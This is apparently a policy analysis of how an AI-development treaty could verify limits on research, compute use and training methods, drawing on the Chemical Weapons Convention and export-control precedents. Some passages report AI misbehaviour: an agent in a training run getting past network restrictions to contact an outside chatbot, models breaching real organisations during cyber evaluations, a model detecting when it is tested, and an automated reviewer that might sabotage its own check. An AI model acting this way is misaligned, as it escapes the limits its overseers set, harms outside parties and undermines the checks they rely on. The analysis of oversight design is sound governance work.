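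### Checking what researchers do

Under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, each government would have an agency that tells researchers in neighbouring fields where the boundary lies and penalises those who cross it. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who accidentally make a restricted discovery. Foreign auditors could work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

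*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) catalogues 28 measures that could help verify such restrictions. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of declared chips, and three at preventing the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, but the catalogue shows how heavily verification depends on that choice.

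If a treaty banned all new training, software could check the power and memory use of monitored chips for signs of it. Scher thinks most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce this way. A rule on data would be especially difficult to write. It might limit how much AI-written text developers can use, which models may write it, or which subjects it covers.

An AI system could also review an organisation's code and report only its finding, for instance that the code contains a new training algorithm. Novelty is a more practical test than progress towards superintelligence, because the reviewer can compare the code with known methods. Organisations could register their research plans in advance. A violation would then result from either a reviewer's mistake or deliberate evasion, so honest confusion would be a less plausible excuse. However, a reviewer may not be able to predict what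 a project will discover.

None of this would reliably find researchers working on a few unregistered chips, and a few chips were enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's list. Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find such researchers. Scher also guesses that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Fear of prosecution would probably also drive some people out of lawful work near the boundary, particularly if the boundary were unclear.

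### Limiting capability work by its share of compute

A company could instead continue its research with a smaller share of its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each frontier company log everything its chips do. Every entry would record the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who ran the job. The log would divide jobs into research and development (R&D), inference for customers, inference inside the company, and monitoring. For inference, it would also record whether the output feeds into training.

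AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide which jobs count as capability work. Dean and Larsen's definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Work that improves both capabilities and safety also counts as capability work.

Two made-up disclosures illustrate the result, one for a company working as usual and one for a company that has moved computing away from capability work.

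| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work thus falls from 66% of the total to 20%. The second row matters because a company can train its next model on conversations with customers. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, expects training and deployment to become harder to tell apart, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*.

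Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of the proposal, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable regime, such as MIRI's. A cap on the share of computing used for capability work also doesn't limit the total amount. If the company in the example increased its total computing 3.3-fold, it could do as much capability work at 20% as it once did at 66%.

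The company would publish its figures every two weeks or so, and an outside auditor would check them. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. A disguised project that used 10% of the compute in that category would have a 96% chance of being among the 30, because 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96. One that used 1% would have a 26% chance. Even if a disguised project were drawn, someone would still have to recognise from the description that it was misclassified.

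Dean and Larsen consider this basic audit too weak for an enforced slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They claim that auditors could still limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. They worry most that companies would use outside computers or misclassify capability work.

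They admit that capability work is hard to define precisely, and devote a supplement to where the line should fall. They think the exact line isn't very important, provided that a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has classed as something else.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, including waiting periods, needs this kind of accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). An auditor can check when the model finished training, but also has to judge whether its later work counts as AI research. In their own nine-month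 version of the wait, Lifland and colleagues would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's wider plan "regulatory capture", because start-ups can't absorb the fixed cost of compliance as large laboratories can. Compute accounting would have the same problem if it applied to every company that trains a model, which is a reason to confine it to the largest companies.

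### Three borderline cases

**Interpretability research** studies how a model's parameters produce its behaviour. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception, but a developer could use the same findings to identify and remove parts of a model that do little, making it cheaper to run. The website version of the MIRI article would restrict a project expected to produce such a saving. The paper's version probably would not, unless the saving was dramatic. Controlled status would suit such projects, since the work could continue while the Research Controls division monitored the results.

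Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, whether interpretability counts as capability work depends on which of their definitions an auditor applies. They count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability work, but they also describe non-capability R&D as having "minimal" effects on capability, which implies it may have some. Under the first definition, interpretability would compete with training for the company's capped compute, and managers might cut it.

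Lifland and colleagues propose a publication requirement for safety work that would avoid this classification. They expect most research to mix safety and capability work, and companies to know much more about it than regulators do. Because the work must be published, a company that used its safety allocation for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. The drawback is that safety researchers might avoid the company's best code and methods to keep them from leaking, which would make their results less useful. Lifland and colleagues would start by reserving only about 5% of compute for such work, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. They would also let companies withhold some code, for example if it revealed a model's architecture.

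**A more efficient optimiser** is a clearer case of capability work. The optimiser is the part of the training program that decides how much to adjust each parameter. If a new one cut the computation needed for training by 30%, a developer could train a model that previously needed 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴. The website version restricts this research, while the paper's version does so only if 30% is "dramatic". If the inventors had been working on a model that predicts protein structures, they could also claim the exemption for specific applications, even though their optimiser might work just as well on a chatbot.

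Dean and Larsen would count the experiments as capability work and allow them under the cap. But the cap does not account for the gain, so a company limited to 20% of its compute could do as much with the new optimiser as it previously could with 29%.

A proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would probably not cover this project if people did the research. The institute would specify which *automated* AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The government would encourage a company to move resources to safer work only if the company crossed a threshold. In the institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they want any rule to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible damage.

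**A dangerous-capability evaluation** might test whether a model can break into computer networks. Running the test doesn't by itself improve the model, so neither version of the MIRI article plainly restricts it. But evaluators often fine-tune a model to find out what it could do with a little more training, and this fine-tuning meets the draft's definition of a training run. It would need approval above 10²² FLOP and an exemption above the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

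The same test can also become training material. In an evaluation, as in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts, so an inspector who saw only the attempts and scores could not tell the two apart. Dean and Larsen's log should help because it records whether the output feeds into training, but the auditor would have to confirm that the company filled in the entry honestly and did not train on the attempts later.

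American bills don't always separate the two activities either. Fist and colleagues quote the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, which would require reports about internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI. Grouping evaluation with development does little harm in a reporting rule, but in a ban it would stop companies from using AI to make their safety tests more thorough.

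Wrongly restricting an evaluation has much worse consequences under a prohibition than under a compute cap. Under a cap, the company loses some of its capped compute if auditors wrongly class an evaluation as capability work. When officials wrongly prohibit one, nobody learns what the model can do, and a researcher who runs it anyway could go to prison. A cap can therefore work with a rougher definition, though it also lets some dangerous research continue.

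### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI chose which of its own work to suspend in two quite different ways in 2026. In one case, it found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and catch up on safety testing, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tool use means a model acting through other software, for instance by running code or opening web pages.

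The phrase "with tool-use" might apply only to inference, which would mean that all training and evaluation of these models had to stop. If it also applied to training and evaluation, OpenAI could still train or test a model that only produced text. OpenAI could decide which reading was right because the pause was voluntary, but under a treaty, rival governments could each choose the reading that suited them. On either reading, the pause covered safety tests in which a model used tools, which are the tests most likely to show whether it would misuse them.

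Tool use is a sensible way to separate restricted from permitted work if the aim is to keep a model away from other people's computers. A model with tools can reach them during training, testing or ordinary use, so the researchers' purpose makes little difference.

Anthropic chose narrower categories. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of scored tasks on which a model practises. Lower-risk training could continue, but an outsider would need to know how Anthropic ranked its environments to check the pause. Ya Libnan, citing Amodei's essay, reports that Anthropic later delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks. An auditor could verify that delay more easily, by confirming that no such run had begun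 before a certain date.

### Evaluations that reached outside systems

Some tests have caused harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

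A rule about where a test takes place would not have prevented this. The ABM Treaty could confine tests to named ranges because an interceptor and its target stayed in a predictable area. But the chips running an AI evaluation can stay in a registered building while the model acts on computers in another country. A treaty that exempts safety evaluations from its limits therefore also needs to specify what a model under test may connect to and who confirms its isolation before the test starts.

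Strict isolation may make some tests less informative. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. An artificial network with no outside connection could give a model another clue that it is being tested. Evaluators can make the simulation more realistic, but a treaty that only required "realistic testing" would pressure them to loosen the isolation.

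### The export control on "intrusion software"

Governments have already written one software rule that restricted defenders along with attackers. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list of technologies with both civil and military uses. Scher considers this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. Officials were mainly concerned about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

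The control defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections in order to extract data or change how a program runs. It covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Defenders need much of the same technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product often writes code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the code to the manufacturer, who may be abroad. Companies also pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control, and security companies and researchers objected that they would need export licences for this everyday work. The department did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to its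 partners to renegotiate the text.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the control on software by replacing "operation" with "command and control", but kept tools for generating or delivering intrusion software on the list. The American rules took effect in 2022. Because an attacker and a defender might hold identical code, the exemptions depend on why someone shares it and with whom.

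An AI treaty could use the same approach for safety findings. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to share or publish prohibited research. If an evaluator discovered that an unfamiliar training method gives models a dangerous ability, other laboratories would need to know enough to recognise and avoid it, but the draft's secure channel for accidental discoveries is meant to stop such information from spreading. An exemption like the one from 2017 would let the evaluator warn named safety staff at those laboratories without publishing the method.

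## Positive lists of permitted methods, models and uses

The export control on intrusion software was a negative list, so exporters needed no licence under it for anything it left out. Under a negative list of training methods, officials have to discover a new method and show that it is dangerous before they can stop anyone from using it. A positive list permits only what it names, so it excludes all new methods by default, including harmless ones. The developer has to persuade officials that a new method is acceptable before using it.

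Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require an authority's approval before training. An authority can decide each case on its merits without a list, but a list of permitted methods, models or uses gives developers a better idea beforehand of what officials will accept.

### The AI Technique Whitelist

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a technical body keep an "AI Technique Whitelist". Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on this list, while smaller runs could use any method. The draft also bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever their method, unless they have an exemption. The whitelist therefore matters mainly for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, or between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

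The list supports the limits on research. Researchers working in secret could test ideas on a small hidden cluster, but they would want far more chips to train a large model with their findings. Scher argues that inspectors would deny them those chips by checking large monitored clusters for new methods. The researchers could still use the methods on undiscovered chips.

The draft does not include the list itself, and its articles set no test that a method must pass to get onto it.

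### A medical-imaging model, step by step

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train a model that finds tumours in CT scans, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. This is a twentieth of the draft's ceiling but five times the level at which the whitelist applies. The company rents 64 H100s in a declared data centre, where the run would take about nine days at half the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

The South Korean government must report the run to the technical body before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. The body's staff would examine the training data, which are patients' scans, under supervision, but a hospital might still refuse, arguing that privacy law forbids showing its records to foreign officials. The technical body could then reject the run for lack of access. Article IV of the draft does not specify what happens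 when its requirements conflict with national law, so such a refusal could lead to a dispute.

Inspectors next compare the code with the whitelist. Suppose the company uses a Transformer and a common optimiser, both on the list. It also hides parts of each scan and trains the model to fill them in. Other developers hide random squares, but this company hides areas along the edges of organs because its engineers found this works better. The method qualifies if the whitelist entry is "reconstructing hidden parts of an image", but not if the entry covers only random squares. The company would say it had adjusted a familiar method, but an inspector could reasonably call it a new one.

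The American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must also approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline and does not require them to give reasons. South Korea could raise a formal concern with the government whose inspectors refused, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain the refusal. If South Korea found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could go to the executive council. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a decision against itself.

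Once training begins, the company may make small changes that the technical body approved beforehand, and must report each one. For example, the company might adjust the parameters in smaller steps if training became unstable. The body can ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define this phrase, which could lead to another dispute.

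The company might avoid some of this with an exemption. The technical body (CTB) may exempt medical technology, and for a run of this size the exemption could create "a presumption of approval from the CTB". That wording does not clearly bind the American and Chinese inspectors, who must approve the run separately. The whitelist rule also has no stated exception for exempt work. Read literally, the draft could exempt the tumour model as medical technology and still forbid the way it hides parts of a scan, though negotiators could fix this with one sentence.

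The draft's exemption for research on specific applications creates a similar mismatch. The company could invent its method, publish it and test it in small runs, but could not use it in the full run until the technical body had listed it.

A mistake could be serious because the draft permits force, as a last resort, against attempts to build superintelligence. It presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation, in violation of the "limits described in Article IV", is making such an attempt. The presumption would apply to a company that trained its tumour model without approval if those limits include the whitelist, but not if they are only the FLOP thresholds, so the draft should specify which it means.

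MIRI's other version of the treaty, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, treats the same run differently. Its Article II does not define a whitelist, and its Article IV does not require one.

| Question | Paper version | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Must the run use listed methods? | Yes | No |
| Who approves it? | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing | The treaty's agency |
| What if nobody replies? | The run cannot start | It may start after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period |
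| Who grants exemptions? | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of the executive council |
| Who receives information about the run? | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |

The company would probably prefer the website version, but the American and Chinese governments might not, since each would have to trust an international agency to notice what the other was training.

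### How finely to describe a method

A treaty can identify a chemical by its structure, but a training method has no equivalent identifier. Both versions of the MIRI treaty broadly define the methods used to create frontier models, listing architectures, optimisers, ways of splitting text into tokens, data curation, data generation, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. The definition leaves out prompting, which does not change a model's parameters. The paper version does not specify whether the whitelist must cover every type of method in the definition. If the whitelist covered only algorithms, developers could keep improving their models through better data.

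Broad entries would permit too much. An entry for "optimisers that adjust each parameter separately" would permit a new optimiser that cut training computation by 30%. An entry that gave the exact formula would exclude that optimiser, but developers would also have to apply for permission to correct a minor flaw in the listed one.

Combinations of methods are harder still. Suppose the whitelist had ten entries for each of the seven kinds of method, and a developer chose one of each. The 70 entries would allow ten million recipes, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Some of the largest gains have come from combining known methods. Reasoning models, for instance, apply reinforcement learning, which is decades old, to language models that already existed. A whitelist with separate entries for the two would arguably have permitted reasoning models.

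The draft does not say whether a combination of listed methods counts as listed. The technical body could list complete recipes instead of individual methods, each with a permitted range for its settings. That would prevent surprises from new combinations but produce many more applications. It would suit exploratory science much less well than routine work such as medical imaging, where many teams could use the same recipe.

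Scher describes a review in which inspectors, without needing a detailed list, would check that every method in a run was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They could fairly easily establish whether a published method was already known by fixing a cut-off date. But companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a developer might claim to have used an unpublished method for years. Governments could have companies deposit descriptions of such methods under seal when the treaty began. Whether a method was relevant to frontier AI would still be a matter of judgment.

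### Proving which code ran

Approving a program is useful only if the company then runs it, so the draft lets the technical body check by rerunning declared work. Inspectors could take one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved version. Repeating 1% of the tumour run would take about two hours on the same 64 chips.

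Suppose inspectors divide the run into 1,000 equal parts and repeat ten at random. If the company used an unlisted method in every part, the first check should reveal it. If it used the method in only a tenth of the parts, the inspectors would have a 65% chance of picking at least one of those parts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). They would also have to allow for small rounding differences between honest runs, and a careful cheat might try to stay within that allowance.

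Rerunning a program requires access to both the program and the data. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include reruns. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, which are meant to confirm what a company ran without revealing its secrets.

The automated code review described earlier could also look for unlisted methods, but Scher warns that a developer might trick the reviewing system or that the system itself might sabotage the check. Inspectors would also need to know that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had changed it afterwards.

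### Lists of models that chips may run

A list of permitted methods does not cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, and their draft has no list of permitted models. That judgment may not hold by the time a treaty takes effect. Writing in 2026, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by then, and perhaps all of it. A ban on human research would then achieve little if anyone could have a model do the same work.

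Scher therefore considers restricting which models a chip may run. Governments could ban named models with a blocklist or permit only named models with an allowlist. They could also permit every model below a certain size. Scher thinks the difficulty of measuring capabilities favours an allowlist, because it would keep a model of uncertain ability off monitored chips until officials were satisfied that it was safe, whereas a blocklist would let it run until somebody proved it dangerous.

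An allowlist also deals better with altered copies of banned models. A blocklist that identifies models by their exact parameters would miss a banned model that a user had changed slightly. An allowlist would exclude the altered model automatically, but it would also exclude every harmless customised version of an approved model. Scher and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, so there could be a great many such versions.

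Officials would still have to judge models' capabilities to decide which to approve. Scher suggests that developers could remove material about AI research from the training data, make a finished model "unlearn" it, or train the model to refuse such work. Evaluators could also try to confirm that a model cannot do AI research. None of these methods is reliable yet, but an allowlist would keep a model switched off while its capabilities are uncertain.

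The chips would then have to prove which model they were running. This is difficult partly because the hardware and software are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check what a chip reports. The closest precedent is digital rights management (DRM), which uses cryptography to stop people from using films, music or software without permission, but Scher says DRM has a poor record.

Copy protection on films is hard to enforce partly because the customer's own device must be able to unlock the film to play it, so a determined customer has both the encrypted film and the key. The owner of an AI chip would be in a similar position. A treaty could be enforced somewhat better, because inspectors and cameras can watch a declared data centre. But a model would need to be stolen only once for others to copy it, as with a pirated film. People could then run the copies on small clusters outside the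 monitoring system, where no allowlist would apply.

### Whether exempt uses stay narrow

The exemptions that Scher and colleagues suggest for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations could also cover runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which carry more risk. Suppose a car company gets an exemption to train a driving model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model learns to predict how other road users will move, read signs and follow spoken instructions, and some of this would be useful outside a car. If its parameters leaked, somebody could train it further for another purpose, using up to 10²² FLOP without approval. The result would be a general-purpose system built on five times the computation that the treaty allows for such systems.

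The tumour model could broaden in the same way. A company might want it to draft reports for doctors, and so build it from a general model that can already write and reason. The product would then have many abilities beyond its medical purpose.

The draft lets the technical body test any model from a declared run. Such tests might show that a driving model can also write software, but they could not show that it lacks every dangerous skill. Regulators might do better to restrict the training data as well. To prevent models from automating AI research, for example, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A tumour detector needs no code in its training data, so a medical company could easily comply. Complying would be harder for a company whose general model had learned to program before the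 agreement. Methods of proving which data went into a model also need more work.

### Who can change the list

The technical body maintains the whitelist, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The draft is unclear about when an ordinary change takes effect. Article III says the body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, which suggests it must wait for a response. Article XIV says it "may change" them subject to the veto, so a new entry might apply until either country vetoed it, and a company could finish a nine-day run before then.

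The technical body's head can make immediate 30-day changes to FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but the clause granting this power does not mention the whitelist. If a listed method turned out to be dangerous, the head would have no clear power to remove it at once. The body could still order a pause for a whole class of training runs, and American or Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve any run that used the method.

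There is no comparable shortcut for adding a method. If a laboratory urgently needed an unlisted method during an epidemic, it would have to persuade the technical body and avoid a veto from either government. One government can therefore stop the use of a listed method by refusing approvals, but a new method can be added only if neither objects. This suits Scher and colleagues, who want the agreement to withstand short-term pressure to relax it.

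Changing the whitelist system itself, for instance by dropping the requirement to use listed methods, would probably take a formal amendment. The executive council can adopt one by consensus, and other countries can only make recommendations. *Article III* in If Anyone Builds It gives them more say, because a conference of all the parties elects the council and revises the treaty's annexes on the council's recommendation. If a whitelist were in an annex, South Korea would have a vote on it.

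### Frozen science and protected incumbents

The main objection to a list of methods is that it delays good ideas along with dangerous ones. Many useful methods have uses nobody foresaw, so an inventor may be unable to explain to an inspector why a new method deserves approval. Researchers may stop trying unusual approaches if they expect to wait months before using them at full scale. Scher and colleagues accept that unchecked "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions. Scher also warns that governments could damage unrestricted research by implementing the controls badly.

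A whitelist could also protect established companies. Their methods are the best known, so officials would probably list them first. Under the MIRI draft, these companies could keep selling models they had trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A newcomer could not match that computation and would normally compete by finding a more efficient method, but the whitelist would bar that method from any run above 10²² FLOP.

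Countries without a leading AI industry also complain that the technical body must share everything it learns about declared runs with the United States and China. If a South Korean company invented a better method, officials from the two countries with the strongest AI companies would be among the first to read about it. The draft requires confidentiality, but the company would have to trust that this requirement would be followed.

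Scher and colleagues would answer that a newcomer with a much more efficient way to train general models is what a halt has to prevent, whatever the newcomer intends to build. They also point out that the agreement encourages specialised applications. They hope the damage outside AI would be "negligible", but they do not estimate how many medical or scientific projects would need an unlisted method.

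Scher adds that automated reviews of research plans could be much faster than reviews by the ethics boards that approve studies on human subjects. That would help with honest, routine applications, but not if the American and Chinese governments disagreed, because each could delay a run for reasons unrelated to its method. The website version's 30-day limit would put some pressure on officials to decide. But *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency extend the period as often as it likes, and leaves it to a company's government to appeal against excessive delay.

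## Lists and named sites in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Iran nuclear deal

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran both combined lists with limits on quantities and places. The MIRI draft would similarly combine its whitelist of AI techniques with compute thresholds and monitored data centres. The Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. The Iran deal regulated one country's nuclear programme in far greater detail, and Iran kept to its main limits for just over three years.

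### A ban that depends on purpose

Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A treaty banning every chemical that can kill people would have shut down much of the chemical industry. But if the treaty had banned only known weapons, governments would have been free to invent new ones.

The negotiators therefore based the ban on a chemical's intended use. Under Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacitation. Permitted purposes include industry,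 farming, medicine, research, protection against toxic chemicals, and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as fuel.

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers chemicals that were unknown when the treaty opened for signature in 1993, as well as familiar ones such as chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's lists. A waterworks may store chlorine, but an army that fills shells with it has made a chemical weapon.

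The condition on types and quantities lets inspectors compare what an owner holds with the owner's stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can explain a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but not several hundred kilograms. But inspectors can't visit every site in the world that holds a toxic chemical, so they use the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look.

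### What the schedules are for

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and the plant poison ricin, and some ingredients for making them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce on a large scale, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Governments must declare certain activities involving scheduled chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations.

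The treaty says that its three schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a poison missing from all of them is still illegal as a weapon. However, it is not subject to routine declaration and inspection.

Some entries name a single chemical, but others cover a family of chemicals that share a basic molecular structure and differ only in specified parts. The entry for sarin also covers similar chemicals that no one has ever made. A chemist therefore can't avoid the entry by slightly modifying sarin, whereas a developer might avoid a rule on training methods by changing a detail.

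### One small production site per country

The rules for Schedule 1 combine a list of chemicals with limits on purpose, quantity and place. They are in Part VI of the treaty's verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. A country may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may have no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility", and the table lists the exceptions.

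| Place of production | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purposes | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | The national limit of one tonne | All four | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

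The annex limits the equipment as well as the output. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. A government that wanted to make a large stockpile there would have to run many small batches while inspectors and instruments monitored the site. A government must give the OPCW the location and detailed diagrams of a new facility 180 days before work begins, and report every year on past and planned production.

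The laboratory exemption spares ordinary researchers this paperwork, much as the MIRI draft exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP. Under either exemption, many small activities can add up to a large total. A hundred laboratories that each made just under 100 grams a year would produce almost 10 kilograms without declaring any of it. The Convention also caps each country's total, but the MIRI draft does not. An annual limit on each country's training computation would help, although the government would have to estimate how much unreported runs used.

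Even a carefully written list can obstruct harmless work. Saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish, is on Schedule 1, and countries originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any amount of it abroad. A change that took effect in 1999 removed the waiting period for shipments of up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use.

### How Novichok agents stayed off the schedules

The Soviet Union began developing the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020) recounts that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. A public list of dangerous AI methods would also risk drawing attention to those methods, since researchers could learn from it which ones to study. A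 positive list avoids this risk by naming only methods that officials consider safe.

In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Three months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, sprayed her wrists with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle and died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The general purpose criterion already made this use of the agent illegal. But Novichoks were not on the convention's schedules, so governments did not have to declare sites that made small amounts for research or protection, as they would have for sarin.

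Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calculates how many molecules one of these entries covers. Four positions in the molecule can vary. Two of them can each hold any of 880 chemical groups, and the other two form a pair with 386,760 possible combinations:

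880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

This leaves out ring-shaped groups and salts, which make the number of possible molecules unlimited. Russia objected that some of the chemicals in these families might not be very toxic. Its version covered only seven members of the two families. It also added one Novichok from outside them and a group of unrelated nerve agents that the United States had once studied, as well as a fifth group that OPCW staff thought did not belong on Schedule 1. Russia eventually dropped the fifth group, and in November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) says this was the first change to the lists of chemicals since the treaty entered into force.

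The change took effect on 7 June 2020, more than 19 months after the first proposal. Even without any objection, it could have taken about a year, because the treaty allows up to 90 days for the OPCW's Executive Council to make a recommendation and another 90 days for members to object, then normally 180 days before a change applies. The treaty also had no rule for sites already working with a newly listed chemical. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) told governments to declare such sites by 2 October if the work would continue the following year. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for training runs in progress when officials change a list.

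In August 2020, less than three months after the change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok that was still not on the schedules. It combined structural features of two of the new entries. One of those entries was the single Novichok from Russia's proposal. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that listing one chemical instead of its whole family left a loophole, and had also pointed out a related family that no entry covered. Kelle concludes that no list of chemical weapons can be complete.

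The general purpose criterion made this poisoning illegal too, but it could not establish who was responsible. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia to explain. According to Kelle, Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. The treaty allowed the other members to demand an inspection at short notice. They had not done so when Kelle wrote, and Kelle doubts that an inspection could have proved who carried out the attack.

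The Convention has worked much better against large stockpiles. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last of the 72,304 metric tons that members had declared (Costanzi 2023, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*).

### A purpose test without lists or inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has only the purpose test. It prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, but has no schedules, production limits or routine inspections. Both treaties ban ricin as a weapon, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a government to declare a facility that makes more than small laboratory amounts of it.

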